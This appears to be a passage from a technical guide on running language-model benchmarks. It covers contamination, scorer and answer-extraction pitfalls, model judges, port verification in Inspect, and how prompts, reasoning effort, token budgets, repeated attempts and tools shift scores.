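The effect of contamination on scores seems to vary a lot between benchmarks. On MMLU, the ten models in the *BenchMarker* study averaged 85% on items found online and 75% on the rest. But on eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the online items, and averaged over all 12, they scored only two points higher on them. Removing the online items lowered GPT-5's overall score from 87.8% to 87.0%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 87.1%. The order of the models didn't change. This comparison can't establish how much contamination matters, because items that circulate online may be easier or harder for other reasons. The check also missed some contaminated items,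 and counting these as clean would have hidden part of any effect.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much memorisation can raise a benchmark score. Suppose a model would get a share *p* of the items right without memorisation, and has memorised a random share *c* of them. Its score rises by *c*(1 − *p*), because memorisation adds nothing on items it would have got right anyway. If the model would have scored 70% and has memorised a fifth of the items, it gets 76%. If the memorised items are all ones it would have got wrong, it gets 90%. For an institute with a pass mark of 80%, the difference could decide whether specialists examine the model.

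### Private, fresh and blind items

The simplest protection is to keep the questions or answers private, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did with part of their collection. But outsiders then can't check the items and have to trust the owner's answer key, which is one source of the disputes over CAISI's private benchmarks. *FindTheFlaws* could dispute seven GPQA answer keys only because its experts had access to the questions. Private questions may also not stay private, because a tester who runs them on a closed model normally has to send them to the developer's servers.

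Testers don't need to keep test items secret if they generate new ones for each run. BeyondBench has 44 kinds of task, including arithmetic on lists, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. For each run, a program picks the settings, such as the number of disks, and creates a problem. If a problem could have more than one solution, solving software either confirms that there is only one or lists them all, and the scorer accepts any listed solution.

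Srivastava and colleagues say that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. If a training set contained 10¹² of them, the chance that it included a given new problem would be below one in a thousand. But for two tasks, including one that involves placing queens on a chessboard, their worked examples give a lower bound of only 10¹² problems, so a training set of that size could contain nearly all of them.

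Generating test items by program sacrifices little openness, since anyone can read the code and the tester can publish the items afterwards, but it limits what the test can cover. A program can make endless Sudoku grids, but it can't yet write GPQA questions as a chemist can. A developer could also train a model on millions of problems from the same generator. Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general method this way as genuine learning. That view is fair if the test is meant to measure skill at these 44 tasks, but such training is a problem if the institute wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

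*VeRA* (2026) stays closer to existing exams by turning problems, including some from the AIME, into templates with a program that computes the answer. Experts checked 220 of the new problems and found no errors. When the researchers made problems harder instead of varying them, only 1,733 of 2,299 passed the first check, and another 454 passed after repairs. Producing new problems hard enough for a saturated benchmark still takes a good deal of expert work.

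NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) keeps the test data under government control. Under the plan NIST (2026) published on 24 July, organisations can submit an original dataset with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, so developers can't train on the test data. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that isn't secret. NIST posts the scores on a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

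AITE began with three image tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Test Results* explains that in the quantum task, a model is given part of a chart of electrical measurements and estimates the probabilities that it shows one quantum dot, two or none. Quantum dots are tiny structures that trap electrons. NIST compares the model's probabilities with labels from experts. The task takes specialist knowledge but mostly tests image reading, so AITE can't yet replace GPQA Diamond. Outsiders also have to trust AITE more than a public benchmark, because they can see the scores but can't search the data for wrong labels.

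The institute could still run GPQA Diamond as a first screen and report the score with and without the seven disputed questions. It could then ask its own scientists to write a smaller private set, with free-form answers to make guessing harder. If it published those questions once it had replaced them, outsiders could check the answer key, though only after the institute had made its decisions.

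## Turning a benchmark into a runnable test

GPQA Diamond comes as a file of questions and answers. Before an institute can run it, someone has to write code that turns each record into a prompt and grades each reply. In Inspect, this code is called a task. According to UK AISI's *Tasks*, a task needs at least a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and can also set options such as time limits. A port is a benchmark rewritten for a new harness. Small choices in a port can change a score by more than ten percentage points, as users of a public leaderboard discovered in 2023.

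### A multiple-choice science test

Take an invented question: which gas forms when zinc reacts with dilute hydrochloric acid? The dataset stores the question, the right answer (hydrogen) and three wrong ones. Inspect then handles it like this:

```
record  ->  question, right answer, three wrong answers
sample  ->  input:   the question
            choices: A oxygen, B chlorine, C hydrogen, D carbon dioxide
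            target:  C
prompt  ->  instructions + question + lettered choices
output  ->  everything the model writes back
score   ->  correct if the model chose C, otherwise incorrect
metric  ->  correct samples / scored samples
```

The task's author usually has to write the code that converts each record into a sample, because few datasets use Inspect's field names. UK AISI's tutorial includes a port of HellaSwag, a test of common sense whose records give the right answer as a number, counting from 0. A short function turns 0 into A, 1 into B and so on. Using the same function on a dataset that counts from 1 would shift every target by one letter, so a model that answered every question correctly would score zero.

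If every record lists the right answer first and the author doesn't shuffle the choices, a model that always replies "A" will score 100%. Inspect can shuffle the choices into the same order on every run, and it updates the target letter to match.

The science test needs only one solver, which lays out the question and choices and calls the model. Other tests chain several solvers, each of which receives the conversation so far, adds to it or changes it, and passes it on. UK AISI's introductory example uses short stories about people who move objects while others are out of the room. One solver asks the model to reason step by step, the next calls the model, and a third asks the model to criticise its own answer.

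A solver can also respond to the model's output. In another of the tutorial's examples, the task is to name the capital of Australia, and the model can request a hint if it can't answer. The solver supplies the hint that the city isn't Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C, then calls the model again. The scorer checks only the final output, so a correct answer gets the same mark with or without the hint. Test authors who care about the difference have to record hint use separately.

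Once the scorer has marked every item, the metrics summarise the marks. Most of Inspect's scorers report accuracy and its standard error, which estimates how much the accuracy would vary by chance with a different selection of items. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains how to use other metrics. If the task runs each item several times, in what Inspect calls epochs, Inspect by default averages the marks for each item first, so an item that the model gets right in three epochs out of four contributes 0.75. The task's author can also limit the messages, tokens, time or money that the model uses on an item.

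Testers can override most of these settings without editing the task. Inspect reads them from four places, each overriding the one before: the task itself, a function for adapting someone else's task, a settings file or environment variables, and the command that starts the run. Inspect searches parent folders for the settings file, so a line left over from another project could change a run without the tester noticing. The log records the settings Inspect actually used, and the tester can export them to a file and start another run from it.

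The scorer is an exception, because no command-line option replaces it during a run. But the log also holds the model's replies, so a tester who finds a fault in the scorer can correct it and rescore the saved replies.

### A free-answer mathematics test

A mathematics test has the same parts. Suppose that one item asks for the exact value of sin 45°.

| Part | What it receives | What it returns |
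|---|---|---|
| Dataset loader | A record with the problem and its answer | A sample with the problem as input and √2/2 as target |
| Prompt template (solver) | The problem | The problem plus an instruction to finish with a line that starts "ANSWER:" |
| Model call (solver) | The prompt | The model's working and a last line, "ANSWER: 1/√2" |
| Scorer | The whole output and the target | A mark, the extracted answer and an explanation |
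| Metrics | The marks for all items | Accuracy and its standard error |

A simple test like this may need no new code. A dataset published on Hugging Face can include a short file that names the fields, solver and scorer, and Inspect builds the task from that file. UK AISI gives a copy of the 2024 AIME as an example.

The model's answer in the table is right because 1/√2 equals √2/2, but whether it is marked correct depends on the scorer.

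### Comparing text

The text-comparison scorers in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* differ mainly in how much of the output they examine. The strictest, `exact()`, tidies up the text and then requires the whole output to equal the target. A model that replies "The answer is 18" to the duck problem fails because of the three extra words. The most lenient, `includes()`, accepts the target anywhere in the output. It would pass "The answer is 180", because 180 contains 18, and "It can't be 18".

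By default, `match()` looks for the target at the end of the output. Its numeric option ignores currency symbols and thousands separators, so it accepts "$1,200" when the target is 1200. Leaving that option off may cause the fault with commas that could mislead three institutes at once.

None of these scorers will mark 1/√2 as correct when the reference answer is √2/2, although the two are equal. They suit tests such as the AIME, where every answer is a whole number, once they are set up to find the answer in the reply.

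### Finding the final answer

Models asked to reason step by step often write a page of working, so most scorers first extract the answer with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to find. A poorly written expression can extract the wrong text. If a model correctly writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18", for example, an expression that matches the first number extracts 16, and the scorer marks the solution wrong.

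Answer letters cause similar trouble in the science test. Suppose the scorer takes the first capital letter from A to D that stands alone, and the model writes "A reactive metal displaces hydrogen from the acid, so the answer is C." The scorer extracts "A" and marks the reply wrong, although C is correct. On a different question whose target was A, the scorer would mark a reply correct if it began the same way but chose C.

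Asking for a marker such as "ANSWER:" avoids most of these errors, but models sometimes correct an answer after giving it. The tutorial's mathematics scorer uses a search function that stops at the first match. If a model wrote "ANSWER: 24", then corrected its working to account for the eggs Janet eats for breakfast and finished with "ANSWER: 18", the scorer would extract 24.

The prompt and the scorer must also use the same answer format. EvalScope's GSM8K template requires the answer in a box, so a scorer that looked only for "ANSWER:" would mark every reply that followed the instructions wrong. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* tells authors to keep the two consistent and to write tests for their regular expressions, including unusual cases.

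Cleaning up a model's reply before scoring it can help, but it can also introduce errors. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tested four models on questions from Greek school and university entrance exams. For questions that needed only a word or short phrase, their scorer removed formatting and cut off explanatory text before comparing the answer with the key. The models still did worst on these questions. In Ancient Greek, Qwen3-32B scored 29% on them and 76% on questions with fixed choices. The short-answer questions may be harder because a model can't guess from a list. But a scorer that cuts off explanations will also discard the answer if a model explains first and answers last, and we can't tell from the percentages alone how much each cause contributed.

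Marking a reply incorrect for having the wrong format is reasonable if the test is meant to measure instruction-following as well as problem-solving. If an institute wants to measure only scientific reasoning, this rule mixes a second ability into the score. Inspect attaches a reason code to these failures, so the institute can count them. If 3% of replies had the wrong format, the model's accuracy could have been up to three percentage points higher.

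### Checking mathematical equivalence

A scorer has to treat an answer such as 1/√2 as mathematics to mark it correctly. Inspect's `math()` extracts the answer, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the target using SymPy, an algebra program. It can handle fractions, roots, percentages, sets and matrices, and it accepts answers in a box or in plain text. It never runs the model's answer as code, which matters when the model under test might write something malicious. If SymPy can't finish the comparison within a set time, `math()` stops and marks the item incorrect, even if the answer is right, and the log records no reason code.

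An equivalence check can also accept wrong answers. If a problem asks the model to factorise x² + 5x + 6, the answer is (x + 2)(x + 3). But a scorer that checks only for equivalence will also accept x² + 5x + 6, because the two expressions are equal. Similarly, it will accept 6/8 when the problem asks the model to simplify 6/8. Scoring such problems correctly requires an extra rule about the form of the answer.

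The scorer in UK AISI's tutorial uses a language model to make this comparison. It handles notation that SymPy can't read, but it would need more work before an institute used it for a real test. It accepts only the bare word "yes", so it marks a correct answer as incorrect if the judging model replies "Yes." with a full stop. It also gives the judge the dataset's whole worked solution as the target, not just the final expression, which makes the comparison harder. And unless the tester chooses another judge, the model under test judges its own answers.

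### Using a model as judge

Some answers vary too much for a fixed rule to grade. Without the science test's four choices, models might reply "hydrogen", "H₂" or "the gas that burns with a squeaky pop". UK AISI's *Model Grading* recommends using a model as a judge for open-ended answers and for facts within a longer text. The judge receives the question, the tested model's output and the target, which can be a reference answer or marking guidance, and returns a grade.

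As in the mathematics example, the default judge is the model under test. A tester who compares two models with this default is using two different judges, and the more lenient one may give itself a higher score. Using the same judge for every run solves that problem, but the judge's errors remain.

Kyriazi and colleagues used Google's Gemma-3-27B to mark open-ended answers from 0 to 1. They gave it detailed rules and told it to behave like a strict Greek national examiner. Gemma still sometimes gave a wrong answer 0.25 for effort, which they regard as slight leniency. If a model got 40% of its answers wrong and the judge gave 0.25 to one in five of those, the model's score would rise by 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

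Judges can also mark correct answers wrong, particularly when the answer key is faulty. On the depreciation problem, a judge that follows the faulty key of $80 will reject the correct answer, $81. A judge that relies on its own arithmetic may overrule the faulty key, but it will sometimes overrule a correct key too.

Evaluators can correct for a biased judge by comparing its scores with people's. Inspect Evals recommends starting with 50–100 items marked by experts or a stronger judge, and provides a tool that uses them to correct the judge's scores. The standard error doesn't reveal this bias because it reflects only chance variation between items, and adding more items won't correct a judge that always scores two points too high.

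Simple agreement with human markers can mislead as well. Balepur and colleagues compared language models with human reviewers at finding writing faults in exam questions. Gemma-3-27B agreed with the reviewers 93% of the time, but faults were so rare that a judge that always answered "no fault" would have matched that rate. Corrected for chance, Gemma's agreement was only 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 agreed less often, 87% of the time, but its corrected figure was 0.30. An institute that relies on simple agreement to test a judge on answers that are nearly all correct could choose a judge that passes everything.

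A tester can also use several judges and combine their grades. By default, Inspect requires a majority, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* describes another rule, which takes the most frequent grade. If two of four judges give "correct", one gives "partial" and one gives "incorrect", the most frequent grade is "correct", but no grade has a majority. Neither rule helps much if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

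### Items without a mark

When the scorer can't interpret a judge's output as a grade, Inspect leaves the item out of the accuracy calculation. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* justifies this by treating the judge as part of the measuring equipment, so an unreadable answer counts against the model under test but an unreadable grade doesn't.

In the policy's example, a run has four items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scoring code crashes on the third, and the judge gives no usable grade on the fourth. By default, Inspect stops the run at the first error. If the tester has allowed the run to continue after a crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2.

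The rule is fair to the model but can distort the score if the missing items aren't typical. Suppose a judge passes 60 answers out of 100, fails 30 and gives no usable grade for ten. Inspect reports 60/90, or 67%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 60%, if all ten were wrong, to 70%, if all were right. Long and unusual answers may be the most likely to confuse a judge, and they may also come from the hardest questions. The log records the number of unscored items, which readers need to interpret the percentage.

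Running an item for several epochs can hide a missing grade. If the judge passes an answer in one of two epochs and gives no usable grade in the other, Inspect's default average for the item is 1, and the summary counts the item as fully scored. The log still records what happened in each epoch.

Custom scorers can introduce a simpler error. Inspect converts its standard marks to numbers, with 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct, and 0 for incorrect or no answer. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* warns that Inspect converts any word it doesn't recognise, such as "pass", to 0. An author who used "pass" for every correct answer would soon notice a score of zero, but might miss the error if only one branch of the code used it, because the score would be only a little low.

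### Scoring the probability of each option

All the methods so far mark text that the model has written. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness can work that way too, but it also offers an older method for multiple-choice questions, in which the model writes nothing. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The harness puts each option after the question in turn and adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

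log P(option | question) = Σ log P(token *i* | question and earlier tokens)

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. There is no final answer to extract, and a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions can still take the test. The result also doesn't vary by chance between runs, since the harness samples no text. EleutherAI's *lm_eval.scorers* fixes the number of repeats for this kind of task at one.

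Scoring options by their total log-probability favours short ones, because every extra token lowers the total. Suppose "hydrogen" is one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and "carbon dioxide" is four tokens with a total of −3.2. Hydrogen has the higher total, but carbon dioxide has the higher average per token, at −0.8 against −2.0. Testers can adjust for length, and doing so may change which option counts as the model's answer.

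A bigger drawback for reasoning benchmarks is that the model can't work through the problem before the harness compares the options. Cobbe and colleagues' small GPT-3 lost about three-quarters of its accuracy when it had to answer without writing out its working. Developers of closed models also don't always let customers see the probabilities. Generated text is therefore the better choice for testing a reasoning model on GPQA Diamond, even though it brings back the problems of extracting answers.

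Inspect has a related scorer that measures the probability a model assigns to the right answer. It reports perplexity, which falls as that probability rises. If the model gives each token of the answer a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Perplexity can show that a weak model is improving before it starts getting questions right, but it isn't directly comparable with accuracy.

### Three versions of MMLU

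In 2023, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models using EleutherAI's harness. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored about 49% on MMLU there, while Meta had published about 63%. Hugging Face then compared three implementations of the benchmark: the original code from MMLU's creators, the version in Stanford's HELM, and the one in EleutherAI's harness.

The three implementations scored answers differently. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM took the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary, so if that token was "The", it marked the item wrong even if the right letter was more probable than the other three. EleutherAI's version at the time compared the probabilities of the complete options, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly.

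LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with the original code and with HELM, but 49% with EleutherAI's version. Falcon-40B scored about 56% with the original code, 57% with HELM and 53% with EleutherAI's version. Falcon ranked above LLaMA on the leaderboard, which used EleutherAI's version, but below it under the other two implementations. None of the three methods was absurd, and all used the same questions and answer key. EleutherAI later brought its version into line with the original, and Hugging Face recalculated the scores.

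Comparisons that mix harnesses are still easy to misread. Kyriazi and colleagues ran their fixed-choice questions in EleutherAI's harness and their open-ended ones in Inspect. In mathematics from the school entrance exams, Qwen3-32B scored 52% on the fixed-choice questions and 89% on the open-ended ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can explain their reasoning well but struggle to choose the matching answer letter. That may be true, but the fixed-choice score came from exact matching under the harness's default settings, while the open-ended score came from a sometimes lenient judge under different settings. Isolating the effect of the harness would require running the same model on the same questions in both.

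### Checking a port

Inspect Evals used to put new ports through a series of checks meant to catch such differences. In 2025, according to Abbas and colleagues, volunteers worked in groups of five to ten engineers for five weeks. Each first wrote a plan covering the test's scope, method, scoring and verification, which a project manager reviewed before coding began. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* adds questions for this stage, such as what score a model would get by guessing or by returning nothing, since marks for an empty reply would mean the scorer is broken.

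Unit tests then check individual parts of the code. An author might feed the scorer "ANSWER: 18", "answer: 18." and "ANSWER: 24" and confirm that it accepts the first two and rejects the last. Inspect Evals also suggests a "gold" solver, which submits the right answer to every item without calling a model. If the score is below 100%, something is wrong with the targets or the scorer. A gold solver won't reveal a scorer that is too lenient, so the author needs to submit wrong answers as well.

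People also read the logs to make sure a leading model or a person could complete the items. This can expose a broken tool that makes a model look weak, or a trick that earns marks without solving the problem. Inspect Evals' later *Evaluation Checklist* called for a written analysis of the logs for each model, using a random sample of 100 items if the run had more than that. AI agents could do much of this work, but a human maintainer still reviewed the code.

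The last check compared the port's score with a published one. Abbas and colleagues don't say whether the 5% limit means percentage points or a share of the published score. For a published score of 60%, five percentage points allows 55% to 65%, while 5% of the score allows 57% to 63%. On a hard benchmark with a published score of 10%, the ranges are 5–15% and 9.5–10.5%, so the percentage-point reading would accept a port that halved the model's score.

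The size of the sample matters even more than the definition. Contributors often ran only part of a test to save money, and a fifth of GPQA Diamond is about 40 questions. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the standard error on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 40 is about seven points. If we assume for simplicity that the published score is exactly right, the check hardly separates good ports from bad ones on that sample. A perfect port would land within five points of the published score only about half the time, and a faulty port that lowered the model's accuracy by five points would pass about four times in ten.

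Scoring a model on a fifth of a benchmark works much better when the benchmark is large. A fifth of GSM8K is about 264 problems, and for a model that gets 90% right, the standard error is under two percentage points.

Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report*, a later set of instructions, drops the fixed threshold. It asks for results from three models from at least two developers, if possible models with published scores. Contributors run the whole dataset or spend $5 per model, whichever is cheaper, and report the difference from the published score alongside the standard error. In the sample report, a model scores 60% on 100 questions against a published 58%, with a standard error of 4.9 points. The plausible range is about 50% to 70%, so the close match is only weak evidence that the port is right. The instructions warn contributors if the budget covers fewer than 20 questions, but even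 with 20 the standard error would be about 11 points.

Even a full run would not reveal some faults. Two errors can cancel out if a bad regular expression lowers a model's score by four points and a lenient judge raises it by the same amount. The overall score would match the published one, though many individual marks would be wrong. A faithful port also keeps the original's bad questions, such as the MMLU-Pro item with two correct answers. Published scores often come from older models, and a scorer that worked for their short replies may fail on a newer model that writes several pages and corrects itself twice.

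Contributors could catch some of these faults by comparing their marks item by item with those from the original code, if that code is public. Matching marks on 40 items are much stronger evidence that the two versions agree than similar averages are, because comparing the same items removes the chance variation between them.

Inspect Evals stopped requiring these checks for new tests on 8 May 2026, when its register replaced code submissions. According to *About the Register*, it made the change because tests with conflicting software requirements were hard to keep stable in one package, and because thorough checks on every submission put contributors off. Developers can include results when they register a test, but Inspect Evals doesn't require a score that matches a published one.

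### Version numbers

A port can change after people have published results from it. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* therefore requires every test in the package to have a version, such as 2-A. The number goes up when a change could make new results incomparable with old ones, such as a corrected scorer, a different prompt or an updated dataset. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently, for example because a setting was renamed. Correcting the regular expression in the science test would turn 1-A into 2-A. If the author also renamed a setting, the new version would be 2-B.

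Inspect writes the test's version number into the log. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats two logs with the same number as comparable and shows how to install an old version to repeat an earlier run. If the numbers differ, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* directs readers to the test's changelog to judge whether the changes matter. Its example is a test of machine-learning skills that moved from version 3 to version 4.

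The version number is reliable only if the maintainers correctly judge which changes could affect a score. It also covers only the test, so if an update to Inspect changed how `math()` compares roots, scores on the sin 45° item could change while the test stayed at 1-A. The log also lists the versions of Inspect and Inspect Evals, so readers can check for this.

A runnable test also needs a fixed version of its dataset. Inspect Evals tells authors to request one exact version, so that an edit by the dataset's owner can't alter the test. This doesn't help if the dataset is taken down, as happened to MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, after the owners of some of the problems issued a copyright notice. UK AISI's catalogue still lists the test, but a tester without a saved copy of the data can't rerun it.

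## Setting prompts, reasoning effort and other test conditions

Once the code and dataset are fixed, a tester has to choose the prompt and decide how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets and whether it can use tools. Together with the questions and the scoring rule, these choices make up the evaluation protocol. They can affect a score more than the choice of model does. On Humanity's Last Exam, changing only the reasoning setting raised one model's score from 8% to 38%.

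### Identical conditions or the best for each model

A tester comparing several models can test them all under identical conditions or test each under the conditions in which it does best. The International Network says testers should always score outputs in the same way, because otherwise a gap between two models may come from the grading. It says how far they standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. Testers learn little about what a model is capable of if they use a prompt that doesn't suit it.

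Inspect Evals tests all models under the same conditions. Abbas and colleagues explain that it uses "unelicited" responses, meaning that nobody adapts the prompt or adds aids for a particular model. There are too many techniques to try them all, and the best ones differ between models. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a common prompt may still favour some models.

The choice of prompt can change which model scores higher. In a hypothetical example, Model A scores 80% with a prompt that asks for step-by-step working and 76% with one that asks only for a letter, while Model B scores 74% and 82%. A leads by six points with the first prompt, and B leads by six with the second. If each model gets its better prompt, B leads by two.

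Tailoring the conditions to each model can also mislead, because the score then partly reflects the testers' effort. A model that a team spent two weeks setting up may outscore one that it tried for an afternoon. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, warns that customising the set-up for each model also risks tuning the set-up to the test. For tests of agents, it suggests using a standard set-up to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do.

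Developers' published scores on GPQA mostly aren't inflated, even though developers choose their own test conditions. Epoch AI compared these scores, for models released between 2023 and 2025, with its own standardised runs and found that most matched closely. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test with a short prompt, which gives developers little to adjust, so the finding may not hold for tests in which models use tools.

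The institute that screens models with GPQA Diamond wants to measure each model's best performance, so it makes sense to tailor the test conditions to each model. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that capability elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. An agency choosing an assistant for its chemists should instead test models under the conditions its chemists will work in.

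### Worked examples and temperature

Worked examples in the prompt show a model how to format its answer and how much working to write. A model that has only learned to continue text may need both, but a reasoning model has already learned to work through problems, so the examples can mainly help it with the format. The difference between EvalScope's four examples and Inspect's ten is therefore likely to matter most for small or old models.

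The wording around the question also varies. Epoch AI found four different prompts in four public implementations of GPQA Diamond. One ends with an invitation to think step by step, while another includes only a request for the letter. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so the differences weren't statistically significant. With only 198 questions, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points.

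Temperature controls how a harness or provider picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* gets a weight of *p*^(1/*T*), and the weights are scaled to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 0 always picks the likelier token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, so even a small chance of picking an unlikely token at each step adds up. An unlikely token can spoil a calculation, but it can also lead the model out of a mistaken approach.

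The default temperature is 0 in EleutherAI's harness for models reached through a provider, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and 1 in the code OpenAI published with gpt-oss. A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies, because providers process requests in batches, which can slightly change the calculations. Some models don't accept a temperature setting. According to UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra is one of them, so Inspect drops the setting and prints a warning. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 for every model may therefore get it for only some of them.

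### Output limits

Output limits lower scores most on hard questions, where models tend to reason longest, and for models that reason at length. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and several companies that host the model allow fewer. A limit of 25,000 tokens, which OpenAI suggests as a starting point, would cut some of the model's answers short.

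Much larger token budgets can raise scores further. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) of UK AISI and two universities gave six models up to 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, instead of the usual 64,000. Scores rose by 11.9 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points. On HealthBench, which tests responses to medical conversations, a far larger budget added only 0.3 points.

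Some of these gains come from extra attempts. The models could submit many answers and earned the mark if any of them was correct. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was right. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems. Still, no model's score on Humanity's Last Exam had levelled off by 64,000 tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score that is still rising when the budget runs out as a lower bound on what the model can do.

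### Reasoning effort

NVIDIA lists percentage scores for two sizes of DeepSeek V4, the large Pro and the small Flash, with reasoning off and at two levels of effort.

| Benchmark | Pro, off | Pro, high | Pro, max | Flash, off | Flash, high | Flash, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 71.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 8.1 | 29.4 | 34.8 |

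Most of the gain comes from turning reasoning on. Raising reasoning effort from high to max adds only a point to Pro's GPQA Diamond score and makes no real difference on MMLU-Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, it adds enough to hide the difference between the models, with Flash at max scoring slightly higher than Pro at high. The same scores are reported elsewhere as DeepSeek's own, but CAISI (2026) also measured 90% for Pro on GPQA Diamond at max.

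"High" is a label that each company defines for itself. It tells a model to reason a lot by the standards of its own training, and no common unit lies behind it. The table shows what five models receive when a tester sets a level in Inspect:

| Model | Tester asks for "low" | Tester asks for "high" | Tester asks for "max" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | low | high | max |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low | high | high |
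| DeepSeek V4 Pro | low, but DeepSeek currently runs it at high | high | max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | high | high | high |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | up to 4,096 reasoning tokens | up to 16,000 | up to 32,000 |

Comparing all five models at "low" would therefore test two of them at high effort and three at lower effort. Intermediary services add their own conversions. For models that need a token budget, OpenRouter translates "high" as 80% of the reply limit, so raising that limit from 20,000 to 50,000 tokens also raises the reasoning budget from 16,000 to 40,000. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the setting is only a ceiling, so even at high effort they may not reason at all on a prompt they classify as easy.

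### Matching by setting, tokens or cost

Matching models by setting is the easiest way to compare them, and anyone can repeat it. Since the labels don't correspond across companies, some testers match positions on the scale instead. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at "max" with GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", which was its top level. This is a fair way to test what each product can do at its highest setting, but a company could improve its result simply by adding a higher level. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and limited all of them to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call.

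A common token limit sets a measurable maximum, but models may use different amounts within it. One model may use 15,000 tokens on a question and another 3,000. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Comparisons at equal token counts are most informative between successive models from one developer.

Matching by cost allows for some of these differences. At the prices CAISI used, a dollar bought about 287,000 output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 222,000 from GPT-5.4 mini. Cost is a useful measure for a buyer, or for an institute that wants to know what a criminal with $1,000 could do. But prices reflect discounts and profit margins as well as computation, and they change, so a comparison matched by cost can go out of date even if the models don't change.

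CAISI compared the costs of DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.4 mini using only questions that both answered correctly. This prevents a model from looking cheaper because it gives up early, but it leaves out the hardest questions and the money spent on failed attempts. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

METR (2026) describes two ways to turn spending and performance into a single figure. A tester can report the score at which performance levels off as spending rises, or the lowest spending that reaches a chosen score. The first has no clear value if the score keeps rising, and the second has none if the model never reaches the target. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of score against compute, as does Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. A curve costs more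 to produce, but it lets readers compare models at the budget they care about. The institute would probably need only two or three levels of reasoning effort on GPQA Diamond, with the tokens and cost of each.

### One attempt or several

If a harness runs each question several times, the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Say a model answers the duck problem ten times and gives 18 (the correct answer) four times, 24 five times and 12 once. Its average mark is 0.4. It scores 1 under pass@*k*, which gives credit if any of the *k* attempts (here ten) is correct, and 0 under majority vote, which marks only the most common answer, 24.

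If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the expected pass@k score is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 30% chance per attempt reaches 97% at pass@10. Blind guessing on GPQA Diamond's four-option questions reaches 94%, so pass@10 is useless for that benchmark. Majority voting keeps blind guessing at about 25%. It raises the score of a model whose errors are scattered across different answers and lowers the score of one that keeps making the same mistake.

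McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that each had a tenth of the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, with the multiple-choice questions removed, the average score rose from 41.7% with one attempt to 60.6% with ten. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts.

Pass@k suits tasks where the user can tell which attempt worked, as a hacker can by running the code. A chemist who asks a model the same question ten times and gets four different answers doesn't know which is right, so an average score or a majority vote better reflects the accuracy the chemist would get.

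### Tools

A model with a calculator or a programming language can avoid arithmetic errors and check its work, and one with web search can look up missing facts. In DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, listed by SemiAnalysis, tools raised the preview version's score from 37.7% to 48.2% and a later version's from 42.7% to 60.0%. The 60.0% score is a fair measure of what the system can do, but a weaker measure of what the model can work out unaided.

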